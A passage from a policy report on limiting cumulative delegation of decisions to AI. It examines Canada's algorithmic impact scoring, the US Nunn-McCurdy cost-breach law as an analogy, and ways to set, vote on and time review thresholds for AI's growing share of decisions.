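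One of these reviews can matter more than millions of entries in the Commission's database. If AI approves a change to how Facebook ranks posts, the change could affect what billions of people see. Meta wouldn't file a statement of reasons for that approval, because it isn't a decision to restrict a particular user's content.

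## Canada's approval levels for automated government decisions

The EU's database counts automated moderation decisions, but nobody has to approve an increase. In Canada, a federal department must score each automated system before using it, and a system with a high enough score can't operate until a senior official or a committee of ministers approves it. But the rules don't require anyone to count the total number of decisions these systems make.

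These rules come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2019 *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment" of officials making administrative decisions, meaning decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive therefore still applies when an employee signs off on every recommendation. Systems still in testing and independent offices such as the Auditor General's are exempt.

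### What each level requires

The score puts a system at one of four levels. The table combines the cut-offs as of May 2026 with the duties in the 2023 text of the directive.

| Level | Score | Human role | Peer review | Public notice | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | None required | None | None | None |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | None required | At least one expert | Plain-language notice | None |
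| III (high) | 51–75% | A person makes the final decision | At least one expert | Notice, plus published details of the system | Deputy head |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | A person makes the final decision | At least two experts | Notice, plus published details of the system | Treasury Board |

The deputy head is the department's most senior official, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the 2023 amendments extended the directive to the government's internal services and required departments to publish their assessments and peer review findings before launch. The government amended the directive again on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Unlike the 2023 text, the current directive requires departments to approve their updated assessments as well as review them.

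Levels III and IV require an explicit decision, since the system stays off until someone approves it. But the Level III approver runs the department that wants the system and may have a backlog to clear. Only Level IV requires approval from outside the department.

The rule that a person makes the final decision is a simple version of the human minimum that Moon and Boudreaux recommend. It has a common weakness, which is that the directive requires "specific human intervention points" but sets no minimum time for reviewing each case.

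### From answers to a score

The department answers a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The version in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, in six areas:

| Area | What the questions cover | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, vulnerable clients, legal authority | 22 |
| System | What it can do, who built it and who answers for it | 17 |
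| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its output, whether it keeps learning | 15 |
| Decision | The decision that the system makes or supports | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, money and the environment, and whether they are reversible | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security, sources, bias | 55 |
| Total | | 169 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks, such as consulting people or setting up a way to appeal. If $R$ is the risk score and $M$ the mitigation score, then:

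$$\text{current score} = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } M < 0.8 \times 77 \\ 0.85\,R & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The level depends on the current score as a percentage of 169. A system with 95 risk points scores 56%, which is Level III. If its department earns at least 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 48%, which is Level II. At Level II, the deputy head no longer has to approve the system, and a person no longer has to make the final decision. Any system with 87 to 99 risk points can drop from Level III to Level II this way. This gives departments a good reason to take precautions, but it also means that paperwork can help remove the requirement for a human decision-maker.

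Because points are added together, a system can have the maximum score for both impact and decision and still be only Level II, with 60 points, or 36%. It would need about 27 more points from the other four areas to reach Level III. Most systems that use personal data would get some of those points, but a simple program that makes very harmful decisions from a few facts might not.

The department scores its own system, once at the start of the design phase and again before launch. If it doesn't know the answer to a question, the instructions are to choose the option with the fewest points. On the risk questions, a department that knows less about its system can therefore end up at a lower level.

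### A pay assistant at Level II

Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC), which handles federal employees' pay, assessed an AI assistant for clearing a backlog of pay problems. Many of them came from a faulty payroll system called Phoenix. The assistant gathers the facts of a case, compares them with the rules and recommends what to do, and a compensation agent decides. At the time of the assessment, PSPC was trying it on synthetic data. PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* gives the points for each answer, in an older version of the questionnaire with different maximums:

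| PSPC's answers | Points |
|---|---|
| The area attracts intense public scrutiny or litigation | 3 |
| The clients are particularly vulnerable | 3 |
| The stakes of the decisions are not very high | 0 |
| The project needs new policy authority | 2 |
| The system supports an officer and does not replace one | 2 |
| The work requires judgement or discretion | 4 |
| The effects are likely reversible, and brief | 3 |
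| Five ratings of the impact on rights, dignity, health, finances and the environment | 6 |
| Eleven questions about data and its sources | 25 |
| Other questions | 6 |
| Total | 54 |

PSPC's mitigation score of 37 was high enough for the 15% deduction, which brought the total to 46 and put the assistant at Level II.

Nearly half of the points came from questions about data, and only 6 came from the five ratings of the decisions' possible effects on people and the environment. PSPC rated the effect on people's finances as "little to no impact", even though the cases concern public servants with pay problems. In its explanation, PSPC mentioned cost savings and faster service but not what a wrong recommendation could cost an employee. It rated the effect on health and well-being as moderate because the agents would have less repetitive work. These answers are easier to defend for a prototype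 on synthetic data than for a system handling real pay.

At Level II, PSPC had to either consult at least one outside expert and publish the review or a summary of it, or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. It also had to post a plain-language notice, consider how the system might affect people of different genders and identities, document the design, and explain any decision that denied someone a benefit or service, but it did not need anyone's approval before the system operated.

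The directive didn't require the compensation agents to make the decisions either, so PSPC chose to be stricter than it had to be at its level. If it later let the assistant close cases alone, it would have to update the assessment. The score would probably rise, but under the rules it wouldn't necessarily reach Level III.

### How departments have complied

Evidence on compliance is limited. In the tool's early days, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported that departments had submitted just one assessment. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* now has assessments of tools for veterans' mental health and disability benefits, private refugee sponsorship, proof of vaccination at the border, and remote reporting to border officials.

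The portal's listing doesn't show levels, so a reader has to open each assessment to find them. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a system that helps manage the employment insurance workload scored 30 and was rated Level I. There doesn't seem to be an official tally of how many systems have reached each level, so it is hard to say how often a deputy head has had to approve a system, or whether the Treasury Board has ever had to.

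Published assessments don't show which systems should have been assessed but weren't. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat seems to have seen this problem, since its *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposes that departments confirm their compliance to the Secretariat. The government also has a public register of its AI systems, the subject of *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026). An outsider could compare the register with the portal, much as researchers compared the two sets of reports from online platforms. A system listed only in the register wouldn't necessarily be in violation, though, because many AI tools aren't used for administrative decisions.

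Old scores are also a poor baseline. The questionnaire had 51 risk questions in one 2024 version, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, and 65 by May 2026. Part of any change in the average score since 2024 could come from the new questions.

### Two hundred systems at Level II

Even if departments complied perfectly, no one would be monitoring the total number of automated decisions. A department that makes 2 million decisions a year about benefits, permits and refunds might introduce 200 systems over a decade, all at Level II. If each system settled 9,000 decisions a year without human involvement, together they would settle 1.8 million, or 90% of the department's decisions. The department would have consulted an expert and posted a notice for each system, but its deputy head would not have had to approve any of them. If it then proposed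 a Level III system for 500 unusual cases a year, the deputy head would have to approve it.

A department's two-hundredth automated system gets the same score as its first if the questionnaire answers are the same, even though by then the department may have few people left who can do the work by hand. The questionnaire asks whether a decision's effects are reversible, which is different from whether the department could resume making the decisions itself. Plans for keeping a service running when its system fails become compulsory only at Level III, so a department whose systems all fall below that level wouldn't need any. The tool's instructions mention the volume of decisions only as a reason to review an assessment more often.

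A department could also stay at a lower level by dividing its work among several systems. One system that checks eligibility for a disability benefit, sets the amount and decides when to stop payments might reach Level III. Three smaller systems doing the same work, each with less data and a narrower task, might all stay at Level II. The directive covers each system but has no rule for adding their scores together.

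Some harms would be visible only when the figures from all the systems are combined. Suppose that 10% of the department's clients belong to a minority, and that the systems wrongly refuse 1% of other clients but 1.3% of this group. Each system handles 900 of the group's cases a year and wrongly refuses about 12 of them, when 9 would be normal. Chance alone would produce 12 or more about one year in five, so the people monitoring that system would have no reason to worry. Across all 200 systems, the group suffers about 2,340 wrongful refusals instead of 1,800, a difference far too large to be chance.

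### Decisions and patterns that governments may not delegate

Engin and colleagues' non-delegable core is one way to think about this gap. It has one part for single decisions and another for patterns.

Engin and colleagues place a decision in the core if it involves fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. Examples include bail, child protection and some welfare decisions. A person must take part in making these decisions, not just review the output afterwards. Canada's rule for Levels III and IV has a similar aim but works differently. One of the four features can be enough for Engin and colleagues, whereas in Canada irreversibility adds a few points to a total score, so an irreversible decision may still end up at Level II.

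Their reason is that AI can't bear responsibility for a decision, however well it decides. They accept that a good system can be more consistent than a group of officials, and easier to inspect and challenge. But if it wrongly takes a child from a family, nobody can sanction it or remove it from office as they could a minister. Having a second AI system check the first doesn't help, because the second can't bear responsibility either.

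Engin and colleagues reject the argument that the officials who wrote the system's rules remain responsible for what it does, because rules written in advance can't cover the unforeseen cases that make these decisions difficult. Their reasoning is persuasive for child protection. It is much less so for working out when an employee's union dues start, though a decision like that probably falls outside the core.

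They also expect the pressure to delegate to grow as AI improves, because officials find it harder to justify overruling a system that is usually right. Canada's scoring may add to that pressure. PSPC's answer that its assistant would be "very effective" added no points, and a less confident answer would presumably have added some. Better systems could then score lower and need less human involvement.

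Australia's Robodebt scheme sent automated debt notices to people on welfare, and officials gradually removed human review from it. Hundreds of thousands of the debts later turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. In Canada, each removal of human review would probably count as a change in how the system works and require an updated assessment. That would give officials a chance to stop, as long as they scored the change honestly.

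The second part of the core deals with the 200 systems. It covers patterns in which many decisions together damage people's collective ability to inform or govern themselves, even though each decision is minor and open to appeal. The main example is content moderation. Removing one post rarely matters much, but millions of removals can narrow what the public gets to read and discuss. Requiring a person to make each decision would be impractical and wouldn't reveal the pattern, so Engin and colleagues require continuous monitoring of all the decisions by an institution with the power to correct the problems it finds.

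Wrongful refusals of permits and refunds don't obviously damage democratic life, so the imaginary department may fall outside this definition. But Engin and colleagues' broader argument about accumulated effects applies to the department. One of their examples is a welfare system that disadvantages a group across many decisions, each of which a claimant could challenge separately. They argue that government can't use such a system legitimately unless somebody can see, assess and correct the accumulated effect.

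Such an institution is often missing. Engin and colleagues cite a 2025 study of generative AI in the UK's Research Excellence Framework, the national exercise that grades universities' research. Universities adopted the technology in different ways, mostly without rules, and no organisation could oversee the overall pattern. They also think it wouldn't be enough for a parliament to examine such systems once a session, because it would be reviewing what had already happened.

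The proposal identifies who is missing, but it sets no share of decisions at which monitoring must lead to a halt or a vote, and no size at which an accumulated effect becomes unacceptable. In the imaginary department, it would give somebody access to the results of all 200 systems and the authority to change any of them. Most of the information may already exist, since the directive requires departments to document their systems' decisions and monitor the outcomes. The deputy head could demand a combined figure at any time, but the directive doesn't require them to.

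## A US law that forces a decision when weapons costs drift upwards

No law or company policy seems to require a decision when AI's total share of decisions reaches a set level, so evidence about how such a rule works has to come from another field. The Nunn-McCurdy Act, a US law from 1982, fixes in advance how far the cost of a large weapons programme can grow before a senior official has to justify continuing it. The comparison is only an analogy, but cost overruns, like AI delegation, build up through many separate choices, without anybody deciding to pay twice the original price.

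Senator Sam Nunn and Representative David McCurdy proposed the law after the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile system went far over budget. It was originally meant to make the Pentagon report overruns to Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, McCurdy expected bad publicity to make officials ask whether a programme was still worth its new price. Senator John Tower was less hopeful and compared the reports to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks". By 1983, the Secretary of Defense also had to certify to Congress the programmes with the worst overruns. In 2009, Congress made termination the default for any such programme that the Secretary didn't certify.

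### Two baselines

The law covers programmes expected to cost more than about 525 million dollars for research and development or 3 billion for procurement, in 2020 prices. Its broader measure of cost is:

$$\text{unit cost} = \frac{\text{development} + \text{procurement} + \text{construction}}{\text{number of units}}$$

A narrower measure counts only procurement. The Pentagon compares each of them with two earlier estimates. The original baseline normally dates from the start of full-scale development, an approval known as Milestone B, and the current baseline is the most recent approved revision. Growth past any one of these limits is a breach:

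| Type of breach | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% or more | 30% or more |
| Critical | 25% or more | 50% or more |

The percentages were the same in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) as in its 2016 report.

In the defence act for fiscal year 2006, Congress added the comparison with the original baseline, because the Pentagon could avoid a breach by updating the current baseline. Suppose a unit cost grows by 14% between one update and the next. The growth never reaches the 15% limit, but after three rounds the unit costs 48% more than originally planned, and after four rounds 69% more. Measured against the original baseline, the third round is a significant breach and the fourth a critical one. When the new rule took effect, 11 programmes with no previous breach turned out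 to have a significant one.

The Pentagon can revise the original baseline only after a critical breach. Later growth is then measured from a higher figure, but at least the reset follows a review that Congress knows about.

### Termination unless somebody objects

After a significant breach, the Pentagon only has to report to Congress. A critical breach requires the Secretary of Defense to find the root cause and estimate what the programme would cost with and without changes to its requirements. The Secretary must also estimate the cost of alternatives and say whether other programmes would lose money. Under the statute, published by GovInfo, the Secretary must then terminate the programme unless, within 60 days of the deadline for the cost report, he or she certifies in writing that:

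- the programme is essential to national security;
- no cheaper alternative would do the job acceptably;
- the Pentagon's cost assessment office considers the new estimates reasonable;
- the programme matters more than those that will lose funding to pay for it;
- its managers are able to control its costs.

Without the certification, the Pentagon can't commit money to major contracts under the programme. Even a certified programme normally loses its latest milestone approval. The Secretary must restructure the programme to address the cause of the overrun, and it needs a new approval before the Pentagon can sign new contracts or extend old ones. The official in charge of approvals can allow exceptions needed for the restructuring, but may not delegate that decision.

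The Congressional Research Service calculates that the process can take up to 255 days from when a programme manager reasonably suspects a critical breach to when the Secretary certifies the programme, or up to 285 days when the cost report follows the president's budget.

### How often programmes stop

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, counted 74 breaches in 47 programmes between 1997 and 2009, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Congressional Research Service lists 37 breaches from 2007 to 2015, of which 24 were critical.

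It names only four programmes that the Pentagon cancelled after a breach: a naval missile defence system in 2001, an armed reconnaissance helicopter in 2008, and later a presidential helicopter and a family of military radios. Three of the four cancellations followed critical breaches, so one in eight of the 24 critical breaches led to termination. Congress made termination the default between the second and third cancellations. The numbers are too small to show whether the change had any effect, but it clearly didn't make termination common.

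The high approval rate doesn't prove that the reviews are a formality, because most of these programmes may have been worth finishing at the higher price. The Secretary must also give Congress the reasons for each part of the certification, although the certification itself repeats the exact wording of the statute. The fact sheet *Amend the Nunn McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight* objects that the Secretary can reinstate a programme however large its overrun or delay.

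Repeat breaches are stronger evidence that some reviews failed to fix the problem. A satellite system for detecting missile launches breached four times between 1997 and 2009. A naval mine-hunting system breached in 2009 and again in 2015.

Breaches averaged about 5.7 a year in the 13 years from 1997, but only 2.4 a year in the decade from 2012. In 2016, however, the Congressional Research Service found that few analysts credited the law for the recent decline in cost growth. Other possible reasons include tighter budgets, better estimates, fewer new programmes and more stable leadership at the Pentagon. The law has done better at its first purpose, which GAO's *DOD Cost Overruns* describes as giving Congress a clearer view of cost growth. Congress now learns about large overruns and their causes, though usually late. More than half of the breaches from 2007 to 2015 occurred during production,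 although most cost growth happens earlier, in development.

### When the measure misleads

Unit cost can change for reasons that have little to do with how well a programme is run. The Pentagon once cut a planned order for one type of small bomb from 24,000 to 12,600 because it expected to need fewer. The price of each bomb fell slightly, from 24,000 dollars to 23,000, but the broader unit cost rose by 17%, a significant breach, because the fixed costs were spread over fewer bombs. Congress has since relaxed the consequences of critical breaches caused mainly by strategic changes in quantity. Such breaches still happen, and *Grey Wolf helicopter cuts lead to cost overrun breach* (Losey, 2024) reports one involving an Air Force helicopter.

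Managers can also change the quantity to avoid a breach. The Marine Corps reportedly reduced a planned purchase of attack helicopters from 105 to 58 for this reason. (Buying fewer can lower the average cost if the buyer drops the most expensive ones.)

An average over a whole programme can hide large cost increases in some of its parts. The estimated procurement costs of the first two Ford-class aircraft carriers had each grown by more than 20% since the 2008 budget, but the class as a whole hadn't breached the law's thresholds. Congress can deal with this by treating parts of a programme as separate subprogrammes with their own thresholds.

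The law also leaves out the cost of operating and maintaining a weapon, which analysts put at two-thirds or more of its lifetime cost. A manager can therefore stay under the threshold by choosing a design that is cheaper to build but more expensive to run. An AI company that counted only delegated research decisions would similarly miss AI taking over its hiring and security.

An independent office can check how a programme classifies a cost breach. In 2010, a programme for destroying chemical weapons reported a significant breach. A senior Pentagon official asked the cost assessment office to examine it, and the office concluded that the breach was critical, which meant a stricter review that the programme would otherwise have avoided.

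### The Sentinel missile

The US Air Force is developing the Sentinel nuclear missile to replace the Minuteman III, which has been in service for more than 50 years. The Pentagon approved full development in September 2020. The programme was originally expected to cost about 77.7 billion dollars, but by January 2024 it was on course to cost about 160 billion, according to Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026). The Pentagon declared a critical breach.

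Most of the increase came from the silos and launch centres rather than the missile. The Air Force had planned to reuse much of the Minuteman infrastructure, but found that a lot of it was too old or too expensive to upgrade.

In July 2024, the Pentagon decided that the Sentinel programme was too important to national security to cancel. It estimated that a restructured programme would cost $140.9 billion, 81% more than the original figure, and withdrew the 2020 approval. The review let the programme continue but forced the Air Force to reconsider the plan. In spring 2025, the Air Force decided to build 450 new silos instead of refurbishing the old ones.

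Engineers kept developing the missile, its command systems and its infrastructure throughout the restructuring, even though approval had been withdrawn, according to the Air Force News Service's *Delivering deterrence* (2026). The same statement gives the end of 2026 as the target for a new Milestone B decision, and the early 2030s, rather than the original 2029, as the target for the first missiles to enter service.

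GAO was more cautious. According to Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026), GAO found in February that the cost was at least $141 billion but still uncertain, software was behind schedule, and the first flight had slipped by about four years to March 2028. GAO saw the breach as a chance to correct earlier mistakes, and said the outcome would depend on how far the Air Force used that chance.

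In April 2026, General Dale White, who oversees the programme, told senators that a new cost estimate would be complete in the summer, according to Defense Daily's *Sentinel Cost Estimate To Be Provided This Summer*. The estimate still wasn't ready in September, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*. The missile itself was making better progress. That month the Air Force announced that it had assembled a complete inert Sentinel upright on a test pad and that flight testing was on track for 2027, according to Stassis's *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (2026).

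On 9 October, the Air Force opened a new environmental review because the new silos differed so much from the plan it had assessed in 2023. Up to 120 of them could be on land it doesn't yet own, according to *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026). The Vanguard USA's *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos* gives spring 2028 as the expected date for the final review, more than a year after the target for the new Milestone B decision. On 2 December, Interfax's *ВВС США утвердило намеченное на 2027 год первое летное испытание МБР Sentinel* reported a statement by the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, that the Air Force had approved flight tests for 2027. Neither the new cost estimate nor the new Milestone B decision appeared to be public by then, almost three years after the breach.

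If the Pentagon sets the new baseline at 141 billion dollars and the number of missiles stays the same, the cost excluding inflation could rise to about 176 billion, more than twice the original estimate, without another critical breach.

### What would carry over to AI

The law's two baselines are probably its most useful feature for anyone designing a limit on AI delegation, because together they catch both sudden jumps and slow growth. But a limit on delegation would have to use percentage points rather than percentage increases, because costs can keep rising and a share can't exceed 100%. If AI already makes 70% of a company's decisions, its share can never grow by the 50% that counts as a critical breach, but if AI makes 1% of them, a rise to 1.5% would be enough.

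The baseline also has to be honest. Pentagon officials and analysts have for decades blamed overruns on unrealistically low first estimates, which help a programme win approval but make a later breach more likely. An AI company would have the opposite incentive, to set its baseline high. If it started measuring only once AI was doing most of the work, AI's share could not grow much further, leaving little room for a breach.

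An AI review could also borrow the default of stopping and the requirement that a named official justify continuing. The Sentinel case suggests that these work best together. The Pentagon considered the missile essential, so termination was hardly a credible threat, but the Secretary still had to explain the overrun, and the programme lost its approval. Anthropic, by contrast, had no obligation to stop when it crossed its own threshold for automated research. An AI review would also have to be much faster. The Pentagon has up to 255 days to certify a programme, while the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

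The analogy is weaker on measurement. The Pentagon can add up costs in dollars, despite disputes about what to include. Delegated authority has no such unit, which is why the same insurer could report that AI decided 16% or 97% of its claims by value. More delegation can also be an improvement, whereas a higher weapons cost is not desirable in itself, so a review would also have to establish whether the growth in delegation was harmful.

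Stopping is also easier for the Pentagon than for an insurer that uses AI to settle claims. When the Army cancelled its reconnaissance helicopter in 2008, it could look for another way to meet the same need. While the Sentinel is late, the Air Force can keep the Minuteman III in service, possibly until 2050, although GAO warns that parts for its yearly test flights may run short. But an insurer that has let its claims staff go would need to recruit and train people before it could switch the AI off. Until then, the AI would have to go on settling claims, even if the insurer's own rules required it to stop.

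## Choosing the level and deciding what follows when it is crossed

The weapons law fixes a measure, a level, a decision-maker and a default in advance. The table compares all eight cases on those points.

| Case | What it counts | Cumulative? | Level | Who sets the level | Who decides on crossing | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment measures | AI's role in the economy, culture and politics | Yes | None | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Delegation continues |
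| RAND's coalition model | People and AI systems in decisive coalitions | Yes, within each body | None, though RAND suggests human minimums | Policymakers | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | Share of research at each level of automation | Yes | None | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Delegation continues |
| Comprehension audits | Gaps in what staff can explain | No | One critical gap | The proposal, with details left to each company | Auditors, then a review board on appeal | Releases stay paused |
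| AI companies' safety thresholds | Models' capabilities and the pace of progress | Not for delegation | For pace, double (Anthropic) or fivefold (OpenAI) | The company | The company | Anthropic may continue, OpenAI promised to halt |
| EU moderation database | Restrictions on users' content, by degree of automation | Yes | None | Nobody | Nobody | Delegation continues |
| Canada's directive | Risk score of each system | No | Above 50% and above 75% | Treasury Board Secretariat | Deputy head or Treasury Board | The system stays off |
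| Nunn-McCurdy Act | Growth in a weapon's unit cost | Yes | 15% to 50%, depending on baseline and type of breach | Congress | Secretary of Defense | The programme ends |

The four schemes that add up AI's role across many decisions set no level at which action is required. The three AI schemes that do set a level apply it to a single system, a single piece of work or the pace of progress, so none of them limits AI's total role.

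### Where a number could come from

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) identifies three main methods that regulators in fields such as aviation and nuclear power use to decide how much risk is acceptable: observing which risks people already take, copying other industries, and weighing costs against benefits. All three are harder to apply to delegation.

Setting a threshold by observing what people already accept makes some sense for the dangers of driving. It works less well for delegation because of what Kahn called the tyranny of small decisions, in which many small choices can add up to a result nobody wanted. If the share of an insurer's decisions made by AI has drifted up to 95%, that isn't evidence that anyone wanted 95%.

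Most regulators seem to have copied their risk limits from one another. Many use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year. They agree much less about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable likelihood ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. Nobody has yet set a limit on total delegation to AI that others could copy. The first one might spread quickly even if it was more or less a guess.

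Few regulators have systematically weighed costs against benefits, and doing so for delegation would require estimating the harm from each additional percentage point of work delegated. It is probably easier to set the level by working backwards from what an organisation must still be able to do. The insurer that needs five trained people to take back its small claims can run a drill to check whether five is enough, but it can't test a 50% limit on delegation that way.

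Koessler and colleagues also point out that a limit covering fewer risks should be stricter. US rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, and now have a single limit of about 100 in a million for all three combined. The same applies to a limit on the *number* of delegated decisions. A ministry that wants no more than 90,000 a year has to limit each of its ten departments to about 9,000. A percentage limit doesn't need this adjustment, because if each department delegates less than 50% of its decisions, so does the ministry as a whole.

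### Voting on the number

If nobody can calculate the right level, the people affected could vote on it. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* recommends median-based procedures for such votes. Suppose the insurer asks five people what AI share should trigger a review. Two employee representatives answer 30% and 40%, and three managers answer 80%, 90% and 90%. The median is 80% and the average is 66%. If the representative who wants 30% says 0% instead, the average falls to 60%, but the median stays at 80%.

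The choice of voters matters much more. If the insurer also asks two policyholders, who answer 30% and 40%, the median drops from 80% to 40%. The paper accepts that people more affected by a system may deserve more weight. It suggests that a deliberative council with expert advice could set the weights, which helps, although somebody still has to choose the council.

The median also resists exaggeration only if everyone prefers levels closer to their own answer. The representative who wants 30% might think a review at 80% is worse than none, because it would take up staff time when it was too late to change anything. That person could raise the median of the original five from 80% to 90% by answering 100%.

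The paper suggests choosing the measures by multi-winner voting, in which voters pick a small set from a longer list and each affected group can get some representation. Policyholders might get a count of wrongful refusals, employees the time they have for each case, and managers the AI share by value. The insurer would then need a rule for whether one measure crossing its threshold is enough to start a review. If one is enough, there will be more false alarms, but if all three have to cross, managers could prevent a review by keeping just one of them low.

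### Boards, parliaments and citizens' assemblies

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) presents the Democracy Levels framework, which describes how much power an organisation has given to a democratic process. The framework is modelled partly on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. The examples below apply it to the insurer.

| Level | Power of the democratic process | Example |
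|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The board sets the AI limit alone |
| L1 | It advises | Policyholders recommend a limit, and the board does what it likes |
| L2 | It writes a rule that applies unless the organisation vetoes or amends it by a procedure fixed in advance | Their limit takes effect unless the board vetoes it |
| L3 | It makes a binding decision | The board can't veto the limit |
| L4 | It starts automatically when a set condition is met | A binding vote follows whenever the AI share reaches 60% |
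| L5 | It also decides when and how to hold such votes | Policyholders can change the 60% |

L4 is the closest to a tripwire, because the organisation commits before knowing whether the result will be convenient. Most company experiments have been more modest. For example, Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for an AI model. It trained a research model on the results and later used one of the principles to train a model it released.

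Ovadya and colleagues don't recommend the highest level everywhere. If the participants are uninformed or unrepresentative, or if outsiders can manipulate the process, a binding vote commits the organisation to a bad decision. The organisation also has to be legally and technically able to carry out the result.

A company board can meet within days and see confidential figures, but its members answer to shareholders who may profit from more delegation. A parliament can bind every competitor in the country, but it often takes years to pass a law. A citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lot, has less to gain from the outcome than a board, but it needs time to learn the subject and depends on others for its information.

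These bodies could share the work. An assembly could propose a level and a default, and a parliament could put them into law. A regulator could then rule on each crossing, since it would have the time and staff to examine the figures. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define how much risk is acceptable, but they encourage AI companies to start experimenting without waiting for regulators.

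Somebody also has to decide whether the threshold has been crossed. *AI of the People* notes that this may itself need a collective decision when the evidence is unclear. If the organisation makes the decision alone, it can set a strict threshold and then conclude that it has not quite crossed it.

### Thresholds that inform and thresholds that bind

Koessler and colleagues argue that a threshold on estimated risk should inform decisions but not determine them, because estimates of the risks from AI are still unreliable. They think a company should consider the threshold along with other evidence, such as what its models can do. Estimates of the delegation share can be unreliable too. If the insurer's figure could be off by ten points, a reading of 52% is weak evidence that the true share has passed 50%, and an automatic halt would be hard to justify.

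Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that companies have strong incentives to decide, after crossing a threshold, that whatever risk they have reached is acceptable. Setting the threshold beforehand makes this harder, but a company that only has to "consider" the result can still explain it away, which is the argument for making thresholds binding.

A threshold can also require someone to make a decision without specifying what it should be. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a threshold could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, which might be able to veto the activity or might have to approve it first. If the regulator does nothing, the activity goes ahead under a veto rule but not under an approval rule. Crossing the threshold could also trigger further tests involving outsiders.

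An organisation could use several thresholds with increasingly strict consequences. Britain's nuclear regulator, for example, considers a plant's risk to a member of the public unacceptable if the yearly chance of death is above one in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if it is below one in a million. In between, many industries require operators to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The insurer could let managers extend the AI's role freely up to 30% by value, require a written explanation to the board from 30% to 60%, and require a board vote beyond that. An error of a few percentage points would then matter less, because moving from one rule to the next is a smaller change than going from complete freedom to a halt.

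Any level will also need revising. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, advises policymakers to provide ways to replace the measure as well as update the number. It cites the EU's AI Act, which identifies models that may pose systemic risk based on the computing power used in training. Under the Act, the regulator can also consider other criteria, such as the number of users, and a scientific panel can raise an alert about models that the number misses.

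They recommend asking when a quantity becomes measurable, how well people agree on measuring it, and whether outsiders can check it. The delegation share does badly on all three. A company can estimate its computing power before it trains a model, but it can't know what share of decisions a system makes until the system is in use. A threshold on the share therefore can't trigger precautions before launch. A score like Canada's works better for that purpose.

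An organisation that can revise a threshold can also use that power to escape it, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it ever had to pause alone. One safeguard would be a one-year delay before any increase in the threshold takes effect. An organisation about to cross the threshold would then have to go through the review under the old rule.

### If nobody decides

Besides stopping or continuing, an organisation could choose as its default to freeze delegation, so that AI keeps the decisions it already makes but gets no new ones. The insurer that has let its claims staff go could apply a freeze at once, but none of the other stricter defaults. A freeze has to apply to the AI's authority and not just to the measured share, because a hailstorm alone can raise that share.

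The default also affects who gains from delay. If delegation continues until the board votes, a manager who wants more of it can stall by sending the board incomplete figures and asking for another meeting. A freeze gives the same manager good reason to get the figures ready, but also a reason to rush the board, so it works better if the board has a minimum time to examine the case.

Approvals could also expire. The insurer's board might approve AI decisions on windscreen claims for two years, after which the claims go back to employees unless the approval is renewed. This makes the board review old delegations as well as new ones, but it works only if the insurer keeps enough trained people to handle the claims.

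### Starting a review in time

If AI's share keeps rising during a review, the review has to start while the share is still well below the level that worries people. The share in Anthropic's index rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, which gives an idea of how far below that level the review should start.

A common way to model the spread of a technology is to assume that the odds grow at a constant percentage rate, since a share can't do so forever without exceeding 100%. The odds here are the share that AI leads divided by the share it doesn't. At 1% they are 1 to 99, or about 0.010, and at 26% they are 26 to 74, or about 0.351. They therefore multiplied by about 35 in six months, or by about 5.9 every three months.

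Suppose the company wants to finish a three-month review before AI leads half of the work. If $L$ is that level, $s$ is the share at which the review must start, and $k$ is the growth in the odds during the review, then:

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{1}{k} \times \frac{L}{1-L}$$

At 50% the odds are 1, so three months earlier they are 1/5.9, or 0.17, which is a share of about 14.5%. The starting point depends heavily on how long the review takes:

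| Length of review | Share at which it must start |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 36% |
| 3 months | 14.5% |
| 6 months | 2.8% |
| 255 days, as for a US weapons programme | 0.7% |

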